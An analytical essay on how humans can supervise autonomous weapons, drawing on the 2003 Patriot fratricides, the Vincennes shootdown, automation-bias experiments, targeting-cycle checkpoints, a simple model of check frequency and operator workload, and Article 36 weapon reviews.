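The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of real missiles in thirty days, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. American Patriots carried out 11 engagements in all, and two of them (18%) were against friendly aircraft. Those two errors amount to about one for every 20,000 coalition flights, so a crew that had watched the system handle thousands of aircraft correctly had good reason to trust it in general. That trust was much less justified when the system identified a target.

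Hawley traces the problem to the origin of the Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and tracks are ambiguous. When the Army first fielded it, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles persuaded the Army to rely on automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

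The training was also narrow. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes the Army's admission, in a briefing, that officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic. Hawley had warned about automatic operation in a 1992 working paper, and he reports that one of the investigators told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. He is not a neutral witness on that point, but the Defense Science Board also concluded that largely automatic operation was a poor match for the conditions in Iraq and called for more operator control.

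The first remedy came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred batteries from firing without specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for batteries to get authorisation, so the decision largely took the Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, and no Patriot fired again in the campaign.

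Slower changes followed. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links for battalion command posts and software that classifies aircraft better. The Royal Air Force's reviewing commander recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Patriot trainees began to practise handling incidents like those of 2003 and to learn how to query the system's classifications. But when Hawley's team observed an operational test of new software in 2006, they found that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still far too common. In 2017 Hawley wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

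### Correct data, wrong picture

The cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing about 290 people. Yet its Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner accurately, according to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The aircraft was inside its assigned air corridor, sending a civilian code, and climbing the whole way.

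The USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The crew decided to fire about seven minutes after detecting the airliner. Early on, an operator briefly picked up a military identification friend or foe (IFF) code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Operators had to move the IFF equipment's search window by hand to follow a target, so the code may have come from another aircraft on the ground. The code did not reappear, but the crew continued to identify the airliner as an F-14.

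In the last half-minute or so before the captain's decision, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him, and later said he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screens he was using could not show altitude in real time. Medical experts consulted by investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure what is happening reject data that do not fit.

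The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives another explanation. The computer had changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy jet. When the captain asked about the old number, he heard that the aircraft was descending, which was true of the jet. This would make the mistake partly a design error, though it does not easily explain the petty officer's repeated reports.

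Senior officers also disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it probably did not determine the decision, while the head of Central Command thought the last report of a descent might have been crucial.

The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, had less advanced equipment and concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed the crew of the *Vincennes* had better information.

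*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the *Vincennes* as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct identification, but the official record does not support this. According to the chairman's endorsement, nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. The crew had correct measurements and made the identification themselves. Advice to trust the system less might have saved the Tornado, but the *Vincennes* crew needed to pay more attention to what their system was showing them.

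### Losing the thread

Experiments help to separate causes that are mixed together in accidents. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, from none to full automation. When the system failed and they had to continue without it, people who had been under full automation took longer to decide. They had perceived the information about as well as those who worked manually, but understood it less well. The loss was smaller for people who had kept a part in the decisions.

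*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse when the automation failed. This harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. An autonomous weapon goes further, since it also carries out the choice.

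Attention also fades. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had observers spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps. They had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened twelve times in each half-hour. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the later ones. Most of the decline came early, which suggests that an ordinary four-hour watch is too long.

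Mackworth's signals were also far more frequent than the events a weapons crew waits for. About 40 American batteries spent thirty days in Iraq and had 11 engagements in total, so a battery would have averaged one engagement in 109 days of continuous operation. The general who asked Hawley to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The comparison with Mackworth is not exact, because a Patriot alerts its crew to a threat and Mackworth's dial gave no alert. Crews were unlikely to miss the symbol, but they had to notice when it was wrong, and wrong symbols were much rarer still.

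Good automation can make it harder for supervisors to know what is happening. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave people a simulated flight task in which they steered and managed fuel while automation watched the engine gauges. Participants whose automation had constant reliability caught about 33% of its failures, while those whose automation alternated between more and less reliable periods caught about 82%. People did well when monitoring was their only task. A supervisor who also has to answer the radio, write a log and watch three other weapons is closer to the condition with several tasks.

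### Too much trust, or too little

Automation bias can lead a person to fail to act because the system gave no alert (an error of omission) or to follow the system's bad advice (an error of commission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the evidence favours it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest military-themed experiment on the subject, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify aircraft, received advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could then change their answers. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and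 on how competent the adviser was said to be. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short briefing on AI could lead recruits who were wary of its advice to rely on it too much.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments in which a total of 558 participants decided whether a simulated drone should fire at people they had briefly seen marked as enemies or civilians. An AI then gave random advice on each choice. Participants reversed most of the decisions it disagreed with, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing. They were ordinary volunteers, and their brief view of each target gave them reason to doubt their memory. Operators with poor images would be in a similar position.

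### Do trained crews do better?

Horowitz and Kahn argued in 2023 that there was no reason to expect the public to differ from the relatively junior personnel who identify aircraft. To test this, Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft identification task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025, and compared 236 of them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, so the public is not a perfect stand-in for military personnel.

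That result is encouraging, but it does not establish that training made the difference. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey. Those who did were not under the pressure of a nearby gunfight or an apparently approaching missile. Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause.

Studies of working professionals have produced mixed results. For *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots missed more than half of the automation failures that came without an alert. Every pilot who received a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. For *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room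 simulator and did not find the expected loss of performance with more automation. Those operators worked in teams on a plant they knew well and had many instruments to consult, whereas the Patriot crew in Kuwait had a relayed radio link and one alarming symbol.

A recent accident suggests that experience at sea has not solved the problem. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One missile hit, and both crew members of that jet ejected. The Washington Times (2025) reports that operators had just changed shift and that the new ones did not know the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was malfunctioning. The aircraft appeared to them as unknown contacts, although other data should have shown that they were friendly. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigation's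 finding that the captain had "low situational awareness", and describes a history of rushed training and failed equipment. According to Task & Purpose, the investigation judged his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

Laboratory experiments are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes people make than to how often a particular weapons crew will make them. Volunteers in these experiments meet far more failures per hour than soldiers do, which probably keeps them more alert, but soldiers have more training and more to lose. Fear can sharpen attention, but it can also narrow it, as seems to have happened on the *Vincennes*.

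### What training and design can fix

Training can prevent some of these mistakes, which partly bears out the claim by supporters of supervised weapons that crews can learn to avoid them. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. It is apparently easier to teach people to question an alert than to notice that one is missing. Two-person crews also did no better than people working alone, so adding a second operator may not solve the problem.

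The type of training matters more than the number of hours. The Army's own board criticised Patriot crews' training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. According to Hawley, a classified Defense Science Board study recommended exercises with confusing scenarios and surprises. This fits the finding that people monitor automation better when they have seen it fail, and such exercises would have been useful preparation for a crew facing a false missile track. But Hawley doubts that simulators can prepare people for truly extreme situations, where skilled intervention matters most. The Army also moved people out of hands-on jobs before they became proficient. During preparation for the 2006 test, the unit completed its scheduled training events but did not meet its performance goals.

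The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* cites government auditors who complained in the 1980s that operational tests of Aegis lacked the kind of stress training that might prepare operators for combat.

Better displays should help too, though there is little direct evidence from weapons. After the *Vincennes*, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. That would have put the decisive fact where the captain was already looking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in software development and procurement contributed to both the *Vincennes* and Patriot accidents. If so, fixing those flaws would be better than training crews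 to compensate for them. Putting launchers on standby in 2003 was an improvised attempt to compensate, and it added a new way to misunderstand the mode.

### What a supervisor is likely to catch

Supervisors are most likely to catch a failure that is conspicuous, takes minutes to develop, and contradicts something they can see for themselves. Examples are a munition that an independent radar shows leaving its approved area and a weapon that keeps firing after the attack has ended. People higher up can also recognise a pattern after the first accident. The Air Force did this in 2003, when it withdrew the Patriots' authority to fire after two shootdowns.

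A single plausible mistake is much harder to catch. The Tornado's symbol matched what the missile crew had trained to fear, they had at most about a minute to respond, and every check they could make agreed with the symbol. Hawley still supports highly automated missile defence where speed requires it, but he thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably. He is right about fast engagements in crowded skies. Supervisors of slower weapons have a better chance of catching a mistake, provided they have fresh information from another source and few other duties.

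Supervisors can also do harm by intervening. Suppose they had stopped 80% of the wrong engagements in Iraq and also, by mistake, 10% of the right ones. With two wrong engagements and nine right ones, they would on average have prevented 1.6 wrong engagements and let 0.9 missiles through. That is a painful trade-off in missile defence, so a supervisor may reasonably hesitate. An operator watching a munition that hunts vehicles on a road can stop an attack on suspicion with less risk, because a troop carrier that escapes may still be a target an hour later. Even so, if the display shows a bus as a "troop carrier" in the third hour, after forty correct symbols, she will probably miss the error.

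## Where in the targeting cycle should checks come, and how often?

An operator who has seen forty correct symbols will probably only glance at the forty-first. One remedy is to add checkpoints where she or someone else must examine the symbol carefully. How much they help depends on whether anyone can still change the outcome at that point, and on how many checks one person can do properly.

### Technical and operational checkpoints

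A technical checkpoint is a function built into the weapon. When the weapon reaches a limit on time, place or confidence, it pauses, alerts the operator, or stops until somebody renews its authority to attack. A munition searching for troop carriers might stop after 20 minutes unless the operator extends the search, or not attack an object that fits the target profile poorly.

An operational checkpoint is a step in a procedure where somebody identifies the target, estimates the harm to civilians, consults a lawyer, approves the attack, or examines the result of a strike. Armed forces had such steps long before they had autonomous weapons.

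Pausing the weapon and having staff review the attack are each weak checks without the other. If the weapon pauses but nobody has decided what the operator should look for, she will probably just press "continue". If the weapon keeps searching while staff review the attack, it may strike before they finish.

A Pentagon directive has included a technical checkpoint since 2012. It required a weapon to complete its engagements in a time frame consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. If the weapon could not, it had to end the engagement or seek further input from the operator. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written by former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work for the think tank CNAS, quotes this rule. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023, and a presidential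 memorandum of June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

A weapon needs a data link to seek input from its operator, and that requirement can decide whether the weapon enters service. After the 1991 Gulf War, American engineers developed a small munition called LOCAAS to find mobile missile launchers. It could fly about 70 miles and search 62 square miles. It passed its tests, but CNAS recounts that Pentagon leaders worried it would attack the wrong things, especially if the search area or flight time grew. A link would have let an operator review the search, but it would also have raised the cost, and an enemy could have jammed or exploited it. The Pentagon never fielded the munition.

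A weapon without a communications link can still have a cruder checkpoint. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, describe fail-safe functions that make a weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it leaves its set area, exceeds its time limit or malfunctions. Nobody examines the situation at that moment, but the attack ends, and a person must decide whether to launch another weapon.

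### What each step asks

Most operational checkpoints come before launch. Ekelhof describes those in NATO's targeting cycle. Mark Roorda, a legal scholar who served with the Dutch marines in Afghanistan, covers the same process in a chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*. The table draws on both accounts and adds the search and match steps, which an autonomous weapon carries out by itself.

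| Step | What someone has to ask | Who answers | What they need to know | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent and guidance | What may the force attack, and within what limits? | North Atlantic Council, then the joint force commander | Political aims, legal mandate, tolerance for civilian harm | Staff have no approved type of target to work on |
| Target development | Is the target lawful and useful, and is the intelligence right? | Intelligence staff, legal advisers, a targeting board | Recent intelligence from several sources | The target stays off the list |
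| Capabilities analysis | Which weapon would work, and whom else would it harm? | Weapons specialists | The weapon's effects and limits, and what is near the target | The commander has no weapon to approve |
| Decision and assignment | Should a unit attack this target with this weapon? | Joint force commander | The results of the earlier steps | No unit has authority to attack |
| Mission planning and launch | Is all this still true, and will it stay true? | Unit commander and operator | A fresh view of the area, the weapon's settings, likely changes | The weapon stays on its launcher |
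| Search | Has anything changed? | Operator | The state of the weapon and its surroundings | The weapon keeps searching, unless its design makes it stop |
| Match | Is this object what the commander meant, and who is beside it? | Operator, if she has a link and enough time | An image of the object and a wider view | The weapon strikes, unless its design makes it wait |
| Assessment | What did the weapon hit, and should the attack continue? | Unit and intelligence staff | Images and reports from the ground | The next strike may repeat the mistake |

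Before launch, an attack cannot go ahead while a check is unresolved. For example, a commander can suspend a target because the intelligence is too thin, and the target then stays off the list until someone improves the intelligence. After launch, the attack goes ahead even if nobody responds to a check, unless a technical checkpoint makes the weapon hold its fire until someone does.

Ekelhof lists several questions for target development besides the legal check: whether the target serves the commander's objectives, whether it is politically or culturally sensitive, what collateral damage is likely, and what would follow from not attacking it. Each target then goes to a board, which typically includes legal and political advisers and representatives of the land, sea, air and special forces.

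Roorda distinguishes targets that staff have fully developed, such as a specific vehicle at a specific place, from those that only belong to an approved set, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type. When a target from the set appears during an operation, staff must collect more data and get the target approved before an attack, a process called dynamic targeting. An autonomous weapon that searches for a type of vehicle skips this step and strikes once it finds a match. A check between the match and the strike would restore the step.

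Roorda himself emphasizes an earlier moment. He argues that every use of force has a point after which people can no longer influence its direct effects. For a rifle, that point is when the sniper pulls the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it is when reprogramming stops being feasible, some time after launch. For a platform that finds and attacks tanks by itself, it is when the platform takes off, even though it may not fire for hours.

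The person who lets an attack pass the point of no return needs to know the present situation, how the weapon will probably function and with what effects, what could change before those effects occur, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. Anyone who is not convinced that the effects will stay within the rules should postpone or cancel the attack. When the vehicle-hunting weapon was launched at 10:00 to search a road for four hours, a commander might have known all of this except what could change by 14:00. A working data link would have moved the point of no return closer to the strike, so a later check could have filled that gap.

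Assessment comes last in the cycle, but when a weapon can strike several times, assessing one strike is also a check before the next. This assessment may take longer than the weapon needs to find another target. Ekelhof notes that civilian harm from air attacks is not always apparent from above and that people may have to visit the site. If a weapon could strike again within a minute, the assessment would help during that mission only if the designers made the weapon wait for it.

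### Can early checks replace late ones?

Ekelhof and Roorda both conclude that people control an attack throughout the targeting process, not just when the weapon is fired. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. Roorda adds that the law requires lawful effects, which people can secure by deciding where, when and against what they use the weapon. On this reading, the law does not require the weapon to tell soldiers from civilians by itself.

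The best evidence for this view comes from real operations. *Redefining Human Control*, by the American research organisation CNA (2018), examines cases in which people made the final decision to fire. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In 2011, soldiers at an outpost in Kunar province, who had been attacked every day that week, saw four figures who seemed to be digging on a ridge, one apparently with a slung weapon. The figures were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the soldiers' attack killed one girl and wounded four.

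An attack in Uruzgan province in February 2010 shows that watching a target for a long time doesn't necessarily help. A Predator drone crew watched two vehicles, later joined by a third, for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times and moved away until they were about 12 kilometres from the American troops. Imagery analysts told the drone crew that they had seen children, but the troops on the ground, who had to decide on the attack, never learned this. Helicopters fired on the convoy and caused 23 civilian casualties. The people involved had hours of live video and many chances to stop, but they had no procedure that got the analysts' doubts to the person making the decision.

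CNA also reports a study of Afghanistan in which the rate of civilian casualty incidents was ten times as high for drones as for crewed aircraft, despite the drones' excellent cameras and precise weapons. It attributes the difference largely to the targeting process around the drones, including a complicated chain of command and poor exchange of information. The figure comes from one period of one war, so it is weak evidence about drones in general, but it does show that a good sensor and a person firing the weapon are not enough to prevent civilian casualties.

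From 2009 the international force in Afghanistan did more of the work of protecting civilians before operations began. Planners considered the risks to civilians in advance and placed snipers where they would reduce the need for artillery and bombs. Analysts established the normal "pattern of life" in an area so that soldiers were less likely to mistake ordinary activity for a threat. Civilian casualties caused by the force fell over time, without any apparent loss of effectiveness or rise in friendly casualties. CNA attributes this to soldiers having fewer judgements to make during combat.

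This is a before-and-after comparison, and other things about the war were changing too. But the explanation is plausible, and it fits the case of the Patriot battery that shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003. According to CNA, an early-warning aircraft had tracked the two jets and reported them as friendly, but the Patriot had not matched that report to its own tracks. Planners had also decided not to set up corridors for returning aircraft. Matching the report or setting up corridors might have saved the pilot before anyone at the battery had to make a decision.

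CNA concludes that governments should stop concentrating on the final decision to fire. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that a final human check does too little when earlier checks are poor. It doesn't show that forces can do without the final check, because soldiers in Afghanistan kept it after the reforms. A late look also did some good in Uruzgan, where the helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw people running in the brightly coloured clothes that Afghan women typically wear.

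Other writers also argue that early control is not enough. Peter Asaro, speaking for ICRAC, warned that the complexity of military planning could become a "smoke screen" that hides the need for people to assess every target. Boulanin and colleagues hold that human involvement in earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use, where users can judge a specific attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini find a Dutch proposal deeply problematic to the extent that it leaves a weapon without human restraint after deployment, especially where civilians are present.

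Another danger of spreading control over many people is that they may assume it exists where it does not, according to an article in Just Security that divides control among designers, commanders and operators. A designer may expect the commander to keep the weapon away from towns, while the commander expects the operator to watch for buses and the operator believes the software excludes them.

Ekelhof's own account suggests that early checks will be least thorough when they matter most. Analysing an enemy's whole air-defence system or fuel supply can take months, and NATO's formal process doesn't start until the Council decides to intervene. After a surprise invasion, forces could run out of prepared targets within days or weeks and then have to react to whatever appears. Commanders would have good reason to use weapons that search for targets themselves, but staff would have had little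 time to study the search areas. Ekelhof also leaves self-defence out of her analysis because it involves no elaborate targeting process, so her argument does not cover ships' missile defences.

Early checks also cannot cover the surroundings of a target that nobody has found yet, so someone has to check again during the search.

### How quickly a picture goes out of date

How often an operator should check depends on how fast the situation changes. In a simple model, relevant changes, such as civilian vehicles turning onto an empty road, happen at random at an average rate of λ per hour. The operator checks every *T* hours, and each check brings her picture fully up to date. The chance that nothing relevant has changed *t* hours after a check is *e*^(−λ*t*).

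If the weapon is equally likely to strike at any moment between two checks, averaging over the interval gives the chance that her picture is out of date when it strikes:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *e*^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*)

If one relevant change occurs per hour on average (λ = 1), a check every 30 minutes leaves the picture out of date at about 21% of strikes. Checking every 10 minutes reduces this to 8%, and every 5 minutes to 4%. With a single check at launch and a four-hour search, the picture would be out of date at about 75% of strikes.

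Only the product of λ and *T* matters. In a desert where something relevant changes once a day, a check every four hours gives the same 8% as a check every 10 minutes on this road. Near a town with four changes an hour, the operator would have to check every two and a half minutes to get the same figure. A single interval for all three places would require far too many checks in the desert and far too few near the town.

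Staff could estimate λ by watching the area for several days, much as analysts in Afghanistan studied the pattern of life. The estimate would be less reliable on a market day or after heavy fighting nearby, when people move at unusual times.

The 21% is the chance that the picture is out of date, not the chance of an unlawful strike or of hitting a civilian, because many changes will happen far from the target. The model also treats changes as independent and their rate as constant, whereas an evacuation can put thirty vehicles on the road at once.

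The assumption about when strikes happen is the most doubtful. A weapon that targets vehicles strikes when it finds them, and their arrival is a change the operator needs to know about. The thirty buses and lorries from the besieged town would make her picture out of date and, at the same time, give the weapon thirty possible targets. Strikes would therefore cluster just after changes, and fixed checks would do worse than the formula predicts.

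It is also unrealistic to assume that every check is perfect. Suppose the operator has a 50% chance of noticing each change at each check, so some changes go unnoticed through several checks. Even if she checked every 10 minutes, her picture of the situation would eventually be out of date about 22% of the time, slightly more than if she checked perfectly every half hour.

### What the checks cost

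Now give one operator eight weapons and let each check take 45 seconds. One round of checks takes 6 minutes.

| Interval between checks | Picture out of date at a strike | Checks that find a change | Operator's time spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 21% | 39% | 20% |
| 10 minutes | 8% | 15% | 60% |
| 5 minutes | 4% | 8% | 120% |

The last row is impossible because she cannot fit 6 minutes of work into 5. In practice she would either shorten each look to about 37 seconds, leaving no time for anything else, or skip some of the weapons, and the log might still record every check as complete.

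Even a 10-minute interval leaves the operator only 4 minutes in every 10 to answer the radio, examine an unclear image and deal with a weapon that is about to strike. If two checks take 3 minutes each instead of 45 seconds, the extra 4.5 minutes are more than she has. The model also makes no allowance for fading attention.

The column of checks that find a change shows that each check is less likely to find one when checks are more frequent. About two in five find a change when checks are 30 minutes apart, but only one in twelve does when they are 5 minutes apart. This is a less obvious drawback of frequent checks, because operators who repeatedly see "nothing new" can learn to stop looking.

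A commander can shorten the interval between checks by giving each operator fewer weapons. An operator who checks four weapons every 5 minutes spends 60% of her time on checks, the same as if she checked eight weapons every 10 minutes. To have all eight checked every 5 minutes, the commander would need two operators.

Research on robots suggests that even this may be too few people. Boulanin and colleagues cite Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who found that one person cannot effectively monitor a system's critical functions, its surroundings and its condition all at once. Under Murphy and Burke's formula, a team needs one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and one safety officer, or 17 people for eight vehicles with one payload each. Armed forces buy autonomous weapons partly to save personnel, so few would accept such a ratio for cheap munitions. But the formula shows how optimistic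 it is to assume that one operator can properly supervise eight vehicles.

### Fixed intervals and triggers

The checks in the model are scheduled by time. Their great advantage is that they don't depend on a person or software detecting a change. They can reveal problems the designers never thought of, because a person looks at the whole scene even when every indicator is normal.

Frequent checks fail because they become routine. An operator with eight weapons and a 10-minute interval makes 48 checks an hour, or 192 in a four-hour watch. If each check ends with a button marked "continue", she will soon be pressing it from habit. Boulanin and colleagues make a similar point about weapons that must wait for human approval. If the approval is a rubber stamp, the weapon is in effect autonomous, even though it appears to be remote-controlled.

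Some designs make it harder to approve by habit. The console could require the operator to enter how many civilian vehicles she can see, which she can't do honestly without looking. It could also show the view at launch beside the current one and have her enter what has changed. Both take longer than pressing a button, so the commander would have to accept a longer interval between checks or fewer weapons per operator.

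Alternatively, an event can trigger a check, such as a vehicle entering a road that was empty, a loss of satellite navigation, a report of people leaving a town, or the weapon's arrival at the edge of its search area. The operator then checks when there is a reason to, and fewer of her checks find nothing.

A trigger can prompt a check only for events that designers chose in advance and that sensors can detect. If the software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier with high confidence, a trigger set for low confidence will not activate. If a bridge collapses 20 kilometres away, the munition's sensors will not detect that traffic is about to change route.

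Suppose, in the model, that triggers report 80% of relevant changes immediately and miss the other 20%. With no other checks, missed changes would accumulate throughout the search. Averaged over four hours, the operator's picture would be out of date about 31% of the time, which is worse than with checks every half hour and no triggers.

Combining triggered and fixed checks works much better. If the operator relies on the same triggers but also checks every weapon each half hour, the figure falls to about 5%, close to what checks every 5 minutes would achieve if they were possible. Triggered checks would take about 8% of her time and fixed checks 20%, for a total of 28%. With three false alarms for every real one, the total would rise to 52%, which is still manageable.

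The result depends on the 80% figure, which is invented, and on the triggers and the fixed checks failing for different reasons. If both rely on the image from the weapon's own camera, a bus that looks like a troop carrier could get past both.

The most valuable trigger for a check is a match, because it comes just before the strike. If an operator can examine each match for 45 seconds, a relevant change will occur during that time in only about 1% of strikes, whatever the interval between routine checks. Checking at each match also removes the worst flaw in fixed checks, because the arrival of the buses would trigger a check. The ICRC's proposed safeguard, an alert early enough for the operator to intervene before an attack, is a check of this kind.

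Having the operator examine every match also has a limit. If each of the eight weapons finds four matches an hour, she has 32 to examine, which takes 24 minutes, or 40% of her time. If matches come at random, about 40% of them will arrive while she is still examining another. This queue is manageable if the weapons need her approval to strike, but then they no longer strike without human intervention. If they instead strike unless she vetoes within a minute, they remain autonomous, but some strikes will go ahead before she has looked at the match.

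### What "frequent" can mean

The number of steps at which a person intervenes is a poor measure of control. CNAS gives the example of the CBU-105, an American bomb that glides to a group of vehicles and releases 40 submunitions, each of which can pick and attack an armoured vehicle. The submunitions strike within seconds, so the force would need 40 operators to approve or stop each one. CNAS adds that a rule requiring supervision at every step could push commanders towards unguided weapons, which do more damage to civilians.

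The objection is sound for checks after release, but a person can examine the vehicles and their surroundings just before the bomb opens. If the submunitions strike within 30 seconds and relevant changes happen once an hour, the person's information will be out of date in fewer than 1% of cases. CNAS itself accepts that designers can build in points, where feasible and valuable, at which a person reviews the system and decides whether to stop, continue or change the plan, so the dispute is about where those points should be.

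A frequent check is therefore one that comes before the picture is likely to have changed, and while someone can still stop the attack. For a weapon that searches where civilians may appear, this leads to a few practical requirements:

- **Before launch:** someone confirms that the facts behind the commander's approval are still true, and estimates how often they are likely to change.
- **On entering the search area:** the operator looks at the area again before the weapon becomes able to strike.
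- **During the search:** the operator makes fixed checks at an interval well below the average time between relevant changes, and extra ones when a trigger reports something.
- **At a match:** the operator examines the object and its surroundings wherever the weapon can afford to wait.
- **After a strike:** the weapon holds its fire until someone has assessed the result, unless it is defending people against an immediate attack.

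The interval between checks can change during a mission. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that a weapon may need less supervision while it travels than when it is in the target area, armed and searching. An operator could leave six munitions almost unattended over the sea and spend her time on the two above the road, as long as the six cannot attack anything on the way.

Defensive weapons need earlier checks, because an incoming missile may reach a ship before anyone can examine the match. The useful checks come when the crew decide to switch the system to automatic, and again whenever air traffic changes. Amoroso and Tamburrini think milder human control may be enough for some defences against rockets and missiles, but not for weapons that pick targets of opportunity in areas full of civilians.

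The check interval a force chooses should determine how many weapons each operator supervises. Forces will be tempted to assign an operator eight weapons because they have eight, and then to describe whatever checks the operator can manage as "frequent". If conditions on a road require a check every 5 minutes and each check takes 45 seconds, one person can supervise about four weapons and still have time to think, so a commander with only one operator should launch no more than four.

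## How can predictability be tested before use and watched during it?

The number of weapons one operator can supervise depends on how often each weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target and how often its triggers miss a change on the road. Nobody can measure these rates during an attack, so they have to come from earlier tests. Someone also has to judge whether those tests covered the place where a commander wants to use the weapon.

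### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I makes part of that judgement a legal duty. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state reviews its own weapons. Some governments negotiating the treaty wanted an international body to do this, but the proposal found little support, according to Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025).

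Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, writes that the treaty does not specify who carries out the review. The reviewer can be a standing committee, a single defence ministry official, or a commander in the field with a legal adviser, though a field commander will rarely have the engineers needed to assess an AI weapon. More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but according to a 2019 article Buchan cites, fewer than 20 countries were known to carry out reviews. The United States, which has not joined, reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

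Most reviews are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough they are, but governments do compare their procedures. Fourteen states did so at a forum in 2015, according to the UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016). *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a third expert meeting on reviewing autonomous weapons, which Australia convened in March 2025.

Reviewers judge a weapon in its normal or expected use. The ICRC holds that they can do this only if the weapon is understandable, predictable and explainable, because they have to anticipate how it will operate. They work from test results, computer models and technical specifications, usually with help from engineers. Much of this material may belong to the manufacturer, and Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and trade secrets can keep it from reviewers. A state that buys a weapon abroad still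 has to do its own review instead of relying on the seller's.

A good test record may not be enough. Buchan warns that if software distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately but nobody can explain how, its compliance "may be more luck than judgement".

A reviewer can also approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that identifies people accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist that limits its use to the speeds, terrain and weather in which it tested well.

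States disagree about when a weapon needs another review. Buchan requires one after a material change, so a lighter drone that burns less fuel would not need one. A Belgian officer quoted on the ICRC's law and policy blog says Belgium reviews weapons again when a modification alters their function. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life. The ICRC wants a new review whenever a change, for example through machine learning, affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets.

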